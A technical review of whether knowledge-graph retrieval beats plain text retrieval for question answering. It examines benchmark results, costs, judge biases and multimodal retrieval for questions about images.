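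Part of the graph's advantage came from longer prompts. Local search gave the reader model an average of 9,770 tokens, compared with 3,631 for text retrieval. Han and colleagues therefore ran text retrieval again with the 70-billion-parameter reader, adding enough passages to match local search's token count.

| Method | Inference | Comparison | Temporal | Unanswerable | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
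| Text retrieval | 94.9 | 56.3 | 25.7 | 91.4 | 65.8 |
| Text retrieval, prompt as long as the graph's | 96.0 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 88.7 | 71.0 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, local | 92.0 | 60.2 | 49.1 | 88.7 | 71.2 |

The researchers conclude that length alone cannot explain the differences. This conclusion is fair for temporal questions, where the graph kept a lead of about five points. But the overall lead shrank from 5.4 points to 0.2, so a developer could get nearly all the benefit on this collection by retrieving more passages. HippoRAG 2's lead on HotpotQA is better evidence for graphs, because the system returned the same number of passages as text retrieval.

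The quality of the graph matters too. Building it with GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini raised the larger reader's overall score with local search from 71.2% to 75.1%. Its score rose from 49.1% to 58.5% on temporal questions but fell from 88.7% to 81.1% on unanswerable ones. The smaller reader's overall score slipped from 69.0% to 68.7% because it lost almost ten points on unanswerable questions. A richer graph contains more facts for the reader to combine, but also more material that could mislead it.

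### Novels and medical guidelines

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Use Graphs in RAG*, argue that ordinary multi-hop questions are too simple to show what a graph can do. A question like the Arden Optics one requires only two facts in sequence. Explaining why a company failed in one market might require financial reports, competitors' plans and changes in regulation. Their benchmark, GraphRAG-Bench, has 4,076 questions at four levels, about novels written before the twentieth century and clinical guidelines for cancer:

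1. Fact retrieval, such as naming the region of France where Mont St. Michel is located.
2. Complex reasoning, which links facts from different places.
3. Summarising, such as describing a character's role in a story.
4. Creative generation, such as retelling a scene as a newspaper article.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers. The accuracy score gives three quarters of its weight to factual agreement with a reference answer and one quarter to similarity between the two answers' embeddings.

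| Method | Novels: facts | Reasoning | Summary | Creative | Medical: facts | Reasoning | Summary | Creative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text retrieval with reranking | 60.9 | 42.9 | 51.3 | 38.3 | 64.7 | 58.6 | 65.8 | 60.6 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 60.1 | 53.4 | 64.1 | 48.3 | 66.3 | 62.0 | 63.1 | 68.1 |
| LightRAG | 58.6 | 49.1 | 48.9 | 23.8 | 63.3 | 61.3 | 63.1 | 67.9 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, local | 49.3 | 50.9 | 64.4 | 39.1 | 38.6 | 47.0 | 41.9 | 53.1 |

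On the novels, HippoRAG 2 matched text retrieval for facts and scored 10 to 13 points higher on the other three levels. On the medical guidelines, its gains were smaller, and it did slightly worse than text retrieval on summaries. Microsoft's local search did well on reasoning and summaries for the novels, but it did worse than text retrieval on every medical task. The medical result is surprising because advocates of graphs often name medicine as a suitable field.

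The benchmark's design favours graphs in one respect. The researchers generated the questions from structured facts that GPT-4.1 had extracted from the documents. A complex reasoning question about a novel had to combine at least three triples. The evidence for every question therefore fits into triples, which isn't true of questions in general.

The text baseline also retrieved only five passages of 256 tokens each. A developer would normally retrieve more for a question that asks for a summary of a character's role. HippoRAG 2 received five passages too, so the amount of text can't explain its lead. The other graph systems kept their default settings and gave the reader far more text.

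Xiang and colleagues evaluated the retrieved material as well as the answers. Evidence recall is the share of the needed claims that the material supports, and context relevance is how well the material fits the question. The table shows both, in percent, for reasoning questions about the novels. It also shows the average prompt length for all questions about them.

| Method | Evidence recall | Context relevance | Prompt length in tokens |
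|---|---|---|---|
| Text retrieval with reranking | 64.5 | 82.1 | 879 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 69.8 | 85.8 | 1,008 |
| LightRAG | 85.5 | 37.5 | About 10,000 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, local | 73.0 | 39.1 | 38,707 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, global | 86.7 | 14.4 | 331,375 |

The paper is inconsistent about the longest prompts. Its text gives up to 40,000 tokens for Microsoft's global search and about 10,000 for LightRAG, but its tables give 331,375 and 100,832. The table above uses the more plausible figure for each system. For global search this is 331,375, because *LiteRAG* (2026) measured between 520,000 and 644,000 tokens per question in its own tests. For LightRAG it is about 10,000, because the settings in the paper's appendix limit LightRAG's retrieved material to three parts of at most 4,000 tokens each.

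Microsoft GraphRAG's material was far less relevant than the passages from text retrieval. The difference was even larger on the medical guidelines, where local search scored below 6% at every level and text retrieval scored between 60% and 92%. Global search uses community reports on the whole collection, so most of its material is bound to be irrelevant to a specific question.

The paper's main text defines context relevance as similarity to the question, while an appendix describes it as a judgement of whether each retrieved piece is relevant. The score does not measure whether the material contains the answer. In the Arden Optics example, similarity would favour P2 and P4 over P3, which has the answer. The score also averages over everything retrieved, so a system can find all the evidence and still score low. LightRAG and global search had higher recall than text retrieval, but their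 readers had to find the useful parts in much longer prompts.

HippoRAG 2 improves accuracy over text retrieval by more when the reader model is more capable. On the medical questions, replacing a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reader with a 14-billion-parameter one raised average accuracy from 56.1% to 59.1% with text retrieval and from 57.1% to 63.9% with HippoRAG 2.

### Irrelevant and false documents

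*Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether a graph protects the reader from bad documents. It used the RGB benchmark, which supplies documents that have already been retrieved and deliberately includes irrelevant or false ones. For each question, Microsoft GraphRAG built a small graph from five of these documents. Because the graph could not affect the search, the experiment tests only whether the reader does better with a graph than with the documents themselves.

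The researchers tested the graph with the benchmark's prompt, GraphRAG's default prompt and two prompts they wrote. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Reader | Documents as text | Graph, benchmark's prompt | Graph, best of the four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining facts, no irrelevant documents | GPT-3.5 | 55 | 84 | 87 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 82 | 80 | 88 |
| Combining facts, 40% irrelevant documents | GPT-3.5 | 34 | 71 | 78 |
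| | GPT-4o-mini | 80 | 73 | 83 |
| False documents | GPT-3.5 | 9 | 1 | 24 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 71 | 11 | 35 |

The graph helped GPT-3.5 a great deal when the model had to combine facts. The paper claims that, with the benchmark's prompt, the graph was always better than text for both models, but its own results for GPT-4o-mini are slightly to moderately worse with the graph. The other prompts produced better scores, but the researchers did not try them with plain text, so the improvement may have come from the instructions. Judging by the percentages, each test probably had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points are unreliable.

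GPT-3.5 gained more than the stronger GPT-4o-mini, whereas in Xiang and colleagues' tests HippoRAG 2 helped larger readers more. This may be because a graph of five documents already connects some of the facts, which leaves a weak reader less to do, while HippoRAG 2 supplies passages that the reader still has to combine.

False documents reduced accuracy more when they were converted to a graph. GPT-4o-mini answered 96% of these questions correctly without any documents, 71% when it read the false ones as text, and at most 35% when it received a graph of them. Extraction may remove details that would have made a false document look suspicious. However, the paper also reports that, with the same prompt, GPT-4o-mini detected the errors every time and corrected 86% of them, which should have produced an accuracy much higher than 35%. The results still give some reason to doubt that a graph filters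 out falsehoods.

When all the documents were irrelevant, the reader model was less likely to decline to answer with three of the four graph prompts than with plain text. Even with the best graph prompt, which told the model to use only the documents, GPT-4o-mini declined just 43% of the time.

### Why early results favoured graphs

In 2024, Edge and colleagues reported that Microsoft GraphRAG's global search produced better answers than text retrieval. Han and colleagues found the reverse on most of their tests and suggested two reasons for the difference. Edge and colleagues used broad questions about a whole collection, which suit community reports, and they had a language model choose the better of two answers without a reference answer.

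Han and colleagues used four collections of stories and meeting transcripts. Most of the questions concern particular people or events, and humans wrote the reference summaries. Global search generally matched these summaries less well than text retrieval did. On QMSum, a set of meeting transcripts, global search scored 3.2% for shared two-word phrases, compared with 6.3% for text retrieval.

They then repeated the comparison with language models as judges and found that the order of the summaries could decide the result. GPT-4o chose Microsoft's local search over text retrieval as giving the more comprehensive summary of a QMSum meeting 97% of the time in one order and 12% in the other. The next table shows how often each judge chose global search over text retrieval, averaged over the two orders.

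| Collection | Judge | Global search more comprehensive | Global search more diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMSum | GPT-4o | 29% | 91% |
| QMSum | GPT-5.4 | 3% | 57% |
| ODSum-story | GPT-4o | 16% | 79% |
| ODSum-story | GPT-5.4 | 8% | 54% |

Global search covered a wider range of subjects but left out more of the details requested in the questions. Its advantage in diversity nearly disappeared with the newer judge.

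The test questions can also be a problem. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, examined the usual method, which gives a language model the beginning and end of each document and asks it to write questions. For the first Harry Potter novel, this produced a question about predicting box-office success and another comparing J. K. Rowling's style with Rick Riordan's, neither of which can be answered from the book. Forty participants rated how well the book could answer a sample of such questions and gave an average of 2.9 out of 5. They gave an average of 4.4 to questions that a model wrote from specific facts and the surrounding text.

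Zeng and colleagues also compared two sets of answers from the same system, LightRAG. With the usual procedure, GPT-4o-mini chose one set 90% of the time because its answers were longer and came first. A 25-token difference between answers of about 200 tokens was enough to create a gap of more than 50 points.

The corrected procedure judges the two answers in both orders, makes them similar in length, repeats the whole comparison 25 times and allows ties. LightRAG's developers had reported that it beat text retrieval on 66.7% of questions about agriculture. Under the corrected procedure, it won 39.1% of the comparisons. Some of the drop comes from using different questions and from allowing ties, which usually made up more than 20% of the results. The two methods were therefore about equal on the agriculture collection, and text retrieval was slightly ahead overall. Another graph system,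 FastGraphRAG, beat text retrieval by less than 10 percentage points.

### What a graph costs

Xiang and colleagues counted the tokens each system used to index one book of about 56,000 tokens. Microsoft GraphRAG used about 655,000 tokens to build its graph, or about 12 for every token in the book. LightRAG used 474,000, HippoRAG 2 used 330,000 and RAPTOR used 116,000.

Text retrieval needs only an embedding model to build its index, so indexing is much faster. On MultiHop-RAG, Han and colleagues built the text index in 135 seconds, compared with 5,560 for Microsoft GraphRAG and 7,702 for the graph of triples. Searching for the whole set of questions was faster with Microsoft's local search, at 1,249 seconds, than with text retrieval, at 1,724. The triples method took 14,434 seconds because a language model expanded the list of entities before the program followed the edges.

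Han and colleagues also counted every token used, from building the index to writing the answers. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, HippoRAG 2 used 17.4 million tokens and scored 0.525, while text retrieval used 4.9 million and scored 0.511. On LongBench v2, HippoRAG 2 used 220.6 million tokens and text retrieval used 32.9 million. HippoRAG 2 correctly answered more of the questions about several documents (40.3% against 35.1%) but fewer of the questions about a single document (33.8% against 37.5%). Nearly all of text retrieval's tokens on LongBench v2 went through the embedding model, which is cheaper per token than a language model, so the price gap would be larger than the token gap.

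*When Is Graph Structure Worth Its Cost?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the costs in dollars. Its system, EffiRAG, uses a graph to find the original passages, as HippoRAG 2 does. The paper compares EffiRAG with other systems on 120 questions that require synthesis across documents. GPT-4o-mini judged each pair of answers in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times.

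| System | Cost of building and answering | EffiRAG's answer preferred | Other system's answer preferred | No consistent preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | $0.139 | 58 | 15 | 47 |
| BM25 and embedding search | $0.145 | 43 | 21 | 56 |
| EffiRAG without a model extracting the graph | $0.226 | 44 | 26 | 50 |
| EffiRAG | $0.408 | – | – | – |
| LightRAG | $0.952 | 93 | 7 | 20 |

EffiRAG cost almost three times as much as hybrid search. It gave a better answer to about a third of the questions and a worse one to about a sixth. The questions were broad, the kind for which a graph should be most useful, and the researchers were testing their own system without reference answers. Even so, the result suggests that a modest graph can improve such answers and that a more expensive graph isn't necessarily better. With 20 documents in most subject areas instead of five, the cost rose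 to $3.24 for a version of EffiRAG that skips unpromising passages, and to $14.61 for LightRAG.

Microsoft's global search is also expensive to query. In one of *LiteRAG*'s tests, it took 163 seconds and cost 6.8 cents per question, compared with 4.3 seconds and 0.09 cents for local search. Local search also scored higher on quality, 0.773 against 0.714.

### Choosing a method for each question, or using both

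Graph and text retrieval often succeed on different questions. Han and colleagues found that the smaller reader answered 13.6% of MultiHop-RAG questions correctly only with local graph search, and another 11.6% only with text retrieval. A system that always chose the right method would answer about 81% correctly, compared with 69% for the better method alone.

Text and graph retrieval were combined in two ways. In the first, a language model classified each question, sending factual ones to text retrieval and those requiring reasoning to graph retrieval. With the larger reader, this improved on the better single method by only 1.1%. In the second, the reader received the results of both searches, and the improvement was 6.4%. But the combined prompt was longer than the prompt for either method alone, and longer prompts had already raised text retrieval's score on this set. For summaries,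 combining the methods was generally no better than text retrieval alone.

The classifier's small gain suggests that it is hard to tell from a question which method it needs. For R²Adapter, Guo and colleagues instead trained a small model on actual search results. Their training set has 14,969 difficult HotpotQA questions. Text retrieval and HippoRAG 2 both placed all the needed documents in the top five for 14,274 of them. HippoRAG 2 alone did so for 662, and text retrieval alone for 33. These counts add up to the total, so the set apparently leaves out questions on which both methods failed. The graph was necessary for 4.4% of the questions in the set.

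The trained model sends a question to the graph only if it predicts a sufficient benefit. This routing reduced graph searches by up to 59% with little change in accuracy. When the prediction is uncertain, a language model also rewrites the question as a chain of triples with blanks, much like a formal query. Guo and colleagues report an average F1 of 66.9 for this system, compared with 65.8 when every question went to HippoRAG 2. Routing saves money on searches, but the developer must still pay for the graph.

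Hand-built graphs don't have to be extracted from text, but they may still need text search. In *Is GraphRAG Needed?* (2026), searching only a ready-made graph put a correct result first for just 14% of questions. The best of the study's three graph systems combined a ready-made graph with embedding search.

A graph is therefore most likely to be worth building when users often ask questions that require connecting several documents or putting events in order. The most consistent gains come from systems like HippoRAG 2, which use the graph only to find passages. For questions about single facts, a good text retriever does as well or better and costs less. Community reports suit requests for an overview, where breadth matters more than detail.

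### Whether graphs reduce redundancy

Graphs made prompts shorter in some tests and longer in others, depending mainly on what the system gave the model that wrote the answer. In *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (2026), triples averaged 875 tokens and text passages 2,814, though these lengths depend on the retrieval settings. Extracting the graph from 51 million characters of text cost about €72. Triples can save space, but in Han and colleagues' tests they left out most of the answers.

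Systems that add an entity's neighbours usually produce longer prompts. *Graph-Augmented Retrieval for Cross-Entity Financial Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports averages of 1,711 tokens for graph retrieval and 955 for text retrieval, with 1.7 and 2.7 relevant entities per 1,000 tokens, respectively. Multiplying these averages gives about 2.9 relevant entities per prompt with the graph and 2.6 without it, so the graph prompts were 79% longer but contained only about 12% more relevant entities. The additional entities may still have been valuable, since answers based on graph retrieval scored higher than those based on text retrieval on 52 of the 100 questions and lower on 23.

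*Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026) found a less favourable result for graph retrieval. In 6 of 200 questions, following a graph's edges recovered a passage that embedding search had missed, but in 170 it added at least one unhelpful passage. Any method that adds passages will add some unhelpful ones, so the small number of recovered passages is the more important result.

According to *TRIAGE* (2026), community reports also produce redundant text whenever only part of a community is relevant to the question. Newer designs try to avoid this by selecting a smaller part of the graph. *LeanRAG* (2025) retrieved 46% less text than the systems it was compared with. But high recall still often comes with a lot of irrelevant text. *Corpus-Guided Dual-Path Propagation for Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that GFM-RAG, a recent graph system, had 83.5% evidence recall and 22.9%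 context relevance on GraphRAG-Bench's creative medical tasks, while text retrieval had 44.9% recall and 58.7% relevance.

These studies count tokens or judge relevance, and neither method shows directly how often a prompt repeats a fact. Even when a graph stores a repeated fact once, a system that returns passages may still return every copy, as HippoRAG 2 would with P1 and P2. To benefit from merging the two reports, the program would have to select one passage for each triple and use the saved space for P3.

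## Retrieval for questions about images

A tourist in Bergen photographs a brick building on the waterfront and asks, "Who designed this building?" This is a two-hop question because the system has to identify the building from the photograph before it can find the architect's name. Suppose the building is the invented Vik House, and one section of an illustrated encyclopedia article about it names the architect, Ana Lund.

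Most of the measurements below come from two sets of questions about images. *Wiki-R1* (2026) describes Encyclopedic-VQA (E-VQA) as having about 221,000 question-answer pairs on 16,700 entities, mainly species and landmarks, with 2 million Wikipedia pages to search. InfoSeek has 1.3 million pairs on about 11,000 entities. Researchers usually search only 100,000 articles for InfoSeek, which is one reason scores are higher on it than on E-VQA.

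### Two ways to search with a photograph

The first route compares images with images. An image-and-text encoder such as CLIP embeds the photograph, and the retriever returns the articles whose illustrations have the most similar embeddings. This search ignores the question, so it returns the same articles for "Who designed this building?" and "How tall is this building?" It can also return articles about different objects that look similar. A photograph of Vik House at dusk may resemble a picture of another brick building more than the encyclopedia's daytime picture of Vik House.

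In the second route, a multimodal model writes a caption for the photograph, and an ordinary text search uses the caption as its query. Mei, Mo and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that early systems worked this way so they could reuse existing text retrieval, but that captions usually leave out fine detail. A caption such as "a four-storey brick building by the water" fits thousands of buildings. A caption that names Vik House makes the text search easy, but to write it the model must already have recognised the building, which is the hard part.

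In *mKG-RAG*, Yuan, Ning and colleagues (2026) measured how often different searches found the right article. The searches in the first four rows use the same CLIP encoder. The last uses a retriever that the researchers trained to encode the photograph and the question together.

| Search | E-VQA, ranked first | E-VQA, in top ten | InfoSeek, ranked first | InfoSeek, in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
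| Image against images | 11.2% | 36.2% | 40.0% | 70.9% |
| Image against text | 3.8% | 13.6% | 20.1% | 49.2% |
| Text against text | 2.0% | 6.4% | 9.2% | 19.3% |
| Text against images | 1.1% | 4.6% | 8.5% | 24.6% |
| Image and question together | 18.9% | 46.2% | 49.7% | 78.0% |

Searching with the photograph worked much better than searching with text, and using both worked best. But the best retriever's top ten results still lacked the right article for more than half of the E-VQA questions.

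### Recognising the wrong thing

*Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent multimodal models without retrieval on ViQuAE, a set of 1,257 questions about pictured entities. On average, 76.3% of the wrong answers came from mistaking the entity for another one. When the entity's name replaced the picture, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly. Multiplying the two figures suggests that naming the entity would fix about 65% of all errors. For these questions, the models usually had the needed fact but misidentified the entity, so retrieving facts about the wrong entity would not have helped.

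*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) distinguishes a further case, in which a model recognises the entity but gets the fact wrong unless the question names it. Adding the name "Vik House" to the prompt might then be enough, without a retrieved passage. Retrieval is most useful for questions the model gets wrong even with the name.

Describing an image more fully does little to help a model recognise what it shows. Min and colleagues took reasoning that had ended in a wrong entity, inserted a sentence just before the first wrong guess, and let the model continue from there. Compared with inserting nothing, a general description of the image raised accuracy by 2.1 points, and a distinctive detail raised it by 13.3. In one example, a model saw a brick campus with a white domed stadium and guessed the University of Northern Iowa. When it recognised the stadium as the Carrier Dome, it correctly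 answered Syracuse University. A system in practice could not expect to gain the full 13.3 points, because the model that proposed the details had seen the answer, and the researchers kept only details from which another model could name the entity. The comparison still suggests why captions make poor queries, since an ordinary caption is a general description.

Multimodal models can identify the entity in an image more accurately when they choose its name from a list instead of recalling it. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Ground Then Rank*, first ran an image search and then showed a multimodal model the names of the 20 best matches. On 2,322 E-VQA questions, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B identified 25.5% of the entities without the list and 40.2% with it. GPT-5.2 improved from 23.4% to 58.0%. The prompt in their method also includes each candidate's visual similarity score, so the names may not account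 for all of the improvement.

### Fetching a look-alike

A model can mistake the subject of an image for something similar. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports that Pixtral-12B took the ocean liner SS Monterey for the RMS Mauretania. An image search makes the same kind of mistake, but often ranks the right article only a few places lower. Ma and colleagues' search, which used a larger encoder than the one in the table above, ranked the right E-VQA article first for 13.4% of questions and in the top 20 for 48.8%. When the model chose among the candidates' names, the right article came first for 35.5% of questions. This is about the same as the 36.5% from EchoSight, whose reranker was trained on E-VQA. Neither method can recover articles that the search left out of the top 20.

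Everyday photographs are harder still. *CRAG-MM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark from Meta with 7,943 images, 79% of them taken with smart glasses. Its image index covers 93% of the entities in the questions, but searching with the whole photograph found only 52% of them. Cropping the photograph by hand to the relevant object raised this to 58%, so background clutter explains only a small part of the gap. Finding text about an object was much easier than finding the object from its picture. A web search, which needs a written query, returned the necessary facts in its top 50 results for an estimated 89% of questions.

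How much confusion between similar-looking things matters depends on the questions. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) sorted one system's failures on OK-VQA, an older set of image questions that require outside knowledge. Confusion between similar-looking things caused 7% of the failures, while poor coverage of rare entities caused 38%, including a failure on a question about Vik House, a building by an obscure architect. A better image encoder would not help if the collection has no article on the building.

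### Finding the right article but the wrong section

An encyclopedia article about a building covers its owners, tenants and restoration, so most of it is irrelevant to a question about the architect. Ma and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a walleye with the question "What does this fish eat?" EchoSight found the right article but selected the section on the walleye as food for people, which mentions only the bait that anglers use. Ma and colleagues' system selected the section on reproduction, which describes what the fish eats at each age.

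On 2,750 questions with labelled evidence, EchoSight found the right article for 39.3% and Ma and colleagues' system for 37.1%, but EchoSight found the right section for only 30.2%, compared with 33.8% for the other system. When it had the right article, EchoSight therefore chose the right section about 77% of the time, compared with about 91% for Ma and colleagues' system. EchoSight's reranker scores the picture and the text together, while Ma and colleagues use a text reranker to compare the sections with the question. The results suggest that the picture helps little once the entity is known.

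### Putting text and images in one ranking

A company's files may include reports, photographs and scanned slides, and a retriever has to rank them all in one list. The scores for text and images are often not comparable. For example, if the encoder gives text higher scores in general, an irrelevant paragraph with a similarity of 0.55 would rank above a photograph that answers the question but has a similarity of 0.40.

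*Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025) found that CLIP's text and image embeddings form separate clusters, so a text query is closer to any text than to a relevant image. When 99% of the documents were screenshots, the few remaining texts dominated the results whether or not they were relevant.

Sun, Peng and colleagues (2026) show in *Chaos in the Text* that newer retrievers have the same problem. The table gives NDCG@10, which is higher when a retriever places relevant documents nearer the top of its first ten results. Each score is an average over six sets of charts, slides and other documents, first with each set searched separately as images, then with all six merged into one collection of texts, images and combinations of the two.

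| Retriever | Separate image collections | Mixed collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 83.5 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 77.6 | 40.1 |
| Jina-embeddings-v5-omni-small | 77.4 | 61.9 |
| Trident, a retrained version of the 2B model | 80.5 | 73.9 |

Merging six collections also makes the search harder because there are more documents, but this cannot explain most of the fall, since Trident lost only 6.6 points in the same merged collection. In a separate test, adding irrelevant texts to an image collection hurt search far more than adding the same number of irrelevant images.

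Ordinary training can leave the problem in place. A retriever learns by giving the correct document a high probability among a set of candidates. If every candidate is a text and every text's score is too high by the same amount *c*, the excess cancels out:

$$\frac{e^{(s^{+}+c)/\tau}}{\sum_d e^{(s_d+c)/\tau}}=\frac{e^{s^{+}/\tau}}{\sum_d e^{s_d/\tau}}$$

Here *s*⁺ is the correct document's score, *s*_*d* is the score of candidate *d*, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the probabilities favour high scores. Training on texts alone therefore never penalises *c*. Trident avoids this by putting a text, an image and a combined version of each document in a single set of candidates.

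### How images affect the reader

An irrelevant picture can lower accuracy even when the question doesn't need one. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gave 13 models a random picture from another question, which lowered their accuracy by a median of 5.0 points compared with text alone. Visual noise lowered it by a median of only 2.1 points. *On the robustness of multimodal language model towards distractions* (2025) added generated pictures and misleading text to science questions and found that larger models were generally more robust. If pictures affect models as text passages do, a look-alike of Vik House would mislead a model more than a random photograph.

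Retrieved text can also interfere with how a model uses an image. In *When RAG Hurts*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave models relevant passages and found that some answers changed from right to wrong. The share of the models' attention on the image fell by 12.1% to 41.1%, and the attention that stayed on the image shifted towards the background. The fall alone is weak evidence of interference, because attention weights add up to 1 and any extra text reduces the image's share. More convincing evidence comes from their remedy, which puts the question after the image and again after the passages, then carries the attention from the first copy over to the second. This raised accuracy over ordinary retrieval by up to 9.2 points on E-VQA and 6.2 on InfoSeek.

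### Building a knowledge graph with pictures

In a multimodal knowledge graph, nodes contain images or parts of images as well as names. A program could match the tourist's photograph to the picture on the Vik House node and then follow the relation "designed by" to Ana Lund. The program uses the photograph only to find the first node, because a photograph doesn't show who designed a building.

mKG-RAG, which first appeared in August 2025, builds such a graph for each illustrated document in advance:

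1. A program divides the article into sections and keeps any section with a picture whole.
2. A multimodal model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, extracts entities and relations from the text, each with a short description.
3. A smaller vision model finds objects in each picture, marks each with a box, and lists relations between them, such as one object standing on another.
4. The multimodal model matches these objects and relations to those from the text. The matching part of the picture then becomes an attribute of the entity. For a relation, the system uses the area that covers both objects.
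5. The program merges identical nodes and edges, but only within one document.

When a question arrives, the trained retriever embeds the photograph and the question together and selects ten documents. The program merges the documents' graphs, scores every entity and relation against the question, and keeps the ten that score highest. It then adds neighbours one step away if they are similar enough to the question. The reader receives these entities and relations along with the passages they came from.

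### Separating the graph from the retriever

Yuan and colleagues tested mKG-RAG on E-VQA and InfoSeek with a reader based on LLaMA-3.1-8B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for mKG-RAG and some of the systems they compared it with. "Trained" means the developers trained the reader for this kind of question.

| System | Uses a graph | Reader | E-VQA | InfoSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
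| LLaVA-MORE, no retrieval | No | Not trained | 16.0 | 8.6 |
| EchoSight, image search | No | Not trained | 24.9 | 18.8 |
| EchoSight, text search | No | Not trained | 21.7 | 30.4 |
| RAG-Anything | Yes | Not trained | 24.8 | 28.4 |
| mKG-RAG | Yes | Not trained | 26.1 | 32.1 |
| ReflectiVA, image search | No | Trained | 35.5 | 28.3 |
| ReflectiVA, text search | No | Trained | 29.2 | 40.1 |
| mKG-RAG | Yes | Trained | 36.3 | 40.5 |

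The trained version leads the best system without a graph by only 0.8 points on E-VQA and 0.3 on InfoSeek, where the best such system, mR²AG, scored 40.2. The paper nevertheless describes its advantage as significant. The scores for the competing systems are uncertain. On E-VQA's single-hop questions, Yuan and colleagues report at most 26.4 for EchoSight, while Ma and colleagues ran it with a Llama reader of the same size and report 41.9. Ma and colleagues' own system, which has no graph and no task-specific training, scored 43.6, compared with 38.4 for mKG-RAG.

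Yuan and colleagues also replaced parts of their own system, which gives better evidence about the graph.

| Version of mKG-RAG | E-VQA | InfoSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 36.3 | 40.5 |
| CLIP image search selects the documents | 31.6 | 38.4 |
| Graph searched with the question and a caption only | 34.9 | 29.1 |
| Graph searched with the image only | 31.0 | 28.3 |
| Text passages instead of the graph | 28.2 | 33.0 |
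| No neighbours added | 35.0 | 40.1 |

When both versions search using the question and a caption, the graph scores 6.7 points higher than passages on E-VQA and 3.9 points lower on InfoSeek. This estimate is rough, because the two versions may have used different text encoders. Removing the graph lowers the scores by 8.1 points on E-VQA and 7.5 on InfoSeek, but this is a less fair comparison, because the version without a graph also selects its passages without the trained retriever. Removing the trained retriever lowers the scores by 4.7 and 2.1 points.

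The trained retriever also searches the graph, so its contribution is larger than it appears in the second row. On InfoSeek, replacing it for the graph search lowered the score by 11 to 12 points, more than removing the graph did. The retriever helped on InfoSeek even though it was trained on E-VQA's training questions.

Following the graph's edges contributed little, as leaving out the neighbours lowered the scores by only 1.3 and 0.4 points. mKG-RAG improved on the model without retrieval by 22.6 points on E-VQA's single-hop questions but by only 9.6 on its two-hop questions, which need two documents and so should benefit most from connections. Yuan and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the lack of any step that breaks a question into parts or searches again. Merging nodes only within a document may also contribute, because it makes no links between articles in advance, though it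 avoids confusing two entities with the same name.

### MKG-RAG-Bench

*MKG-RAG-BENCH* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the KDD conference in August, tests retrieval from multimodal graphs separately from the answers. A pilot study first used MedMKG, a graph built from chest X-rays and medical terminology, to answer two existing sets of questions about medical images. Every version with retrieval did worse than the model alone. The researchers suggest that the graph often lacked the needed facts and supplied irrelevant ones instead.

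They then built a benchmark in which the graph always contains the answer. GPT-5 first discarded triples that make poor questions, such as (Sun, is a, star). A program then hid either the relation or the tail entity of each remaining triple, and GPT-5 wrote a question about the missing part. If the head entity had a picture, the picture replaced its name, as in "Which city is the landmark in the image located in?" The general part uses 25,517 triples and has 6,115 test questions, and the medical part uses 18,468 triples and has 599 test questions. Pictures accompany 30% of the general questions and 43% of the medical ones.

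The researchers tested four kinds of retriever. All were built on a small CLIP encoder, and none were trained on the benchmark. The text-only retriever uses no images, while the captioning retriever converts them into written descriptions. The fusion retriever averages the image and text embeddings. The reranking retriever selects candidates by image, then reorders them by text. The table shows the share of correct triples that each retriever ranked in its top five when searching the whole graph.

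| Retriever | General, text questions | General, image questions | Medical, text questions | Medical, image questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | 59.8% | 6.2% | 47.4% | 0.0% |
| Captioning | 61.1% | 1.7% | 47.1% | 0.0% |
| Fusion | 61.4% | 64.1% | 47.4% | 4.3% |
| Reranking | 59.7% | 33.8% | 47.2% | 8.6% |

All four performed about equally on text questions. On image questions, captioning did even worse than ignoring the picture. The captions came from BLIP, an old model, and would be better if they came from a current model that can name landmarks. Fusion worked well on general questions, but the test questions were easier than a tourist's would be. To avoid identical images, the researchers cropped, rotated or recoloured the picture, or swapped it for another of the same entity. The first three changes keep the original photograph, which is much easier to match than a new one.

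No retriever worked well on the medical images. X-rays differ only in small details, so a general encoder is poorly suited to telling them apart. But reranking placed 51% of the correct triples in its top 50, so a stronger second stage might recover some of them.

GPT-5 answered better when the retriever was better. On general image questions, its F1 was 14.8 without retrieval, 24.6 with reranking and 32.9 with fusion. Five random triples raised F1 from 14.8 to 18.0. The researchers suggest that GPT-5 used relevant triples when they happened to appear, but random selection found well under 1% of the correct ones. A likelier explanation is that GPT-5 learned from the triples what kind of short answer the test expects. If so, part of every retriever's gain is unrelated to the facts it found.

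The benchmark includes no system that retrieves text passages, and each question requires only one triple, so it cannot show whether graphs are better than passages or whether following edges helps. It does show that retrieval can return the wrong facts even when the graph is clean and guaranteed to contain the answer. A triple about the wrong building is as short and exact as one about the right building, and it gives the reader a definite but false answer.

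### Whether images strengthen the case for graphs

The case for graphs is weaker for questions about images than for text questions. A graph is most useful once the search has found the right starting node, and finding it is the main difficulty with a photograph. In a text question, the name "Arden Optics" leads straight to a node. The system has to match a photograph of Vik House by appearance, and the relations in the graph don't make that match more reliable. Once the system knows the building's name, "Who designed it?" is a single-fact question, and text retrieval already does well on those.

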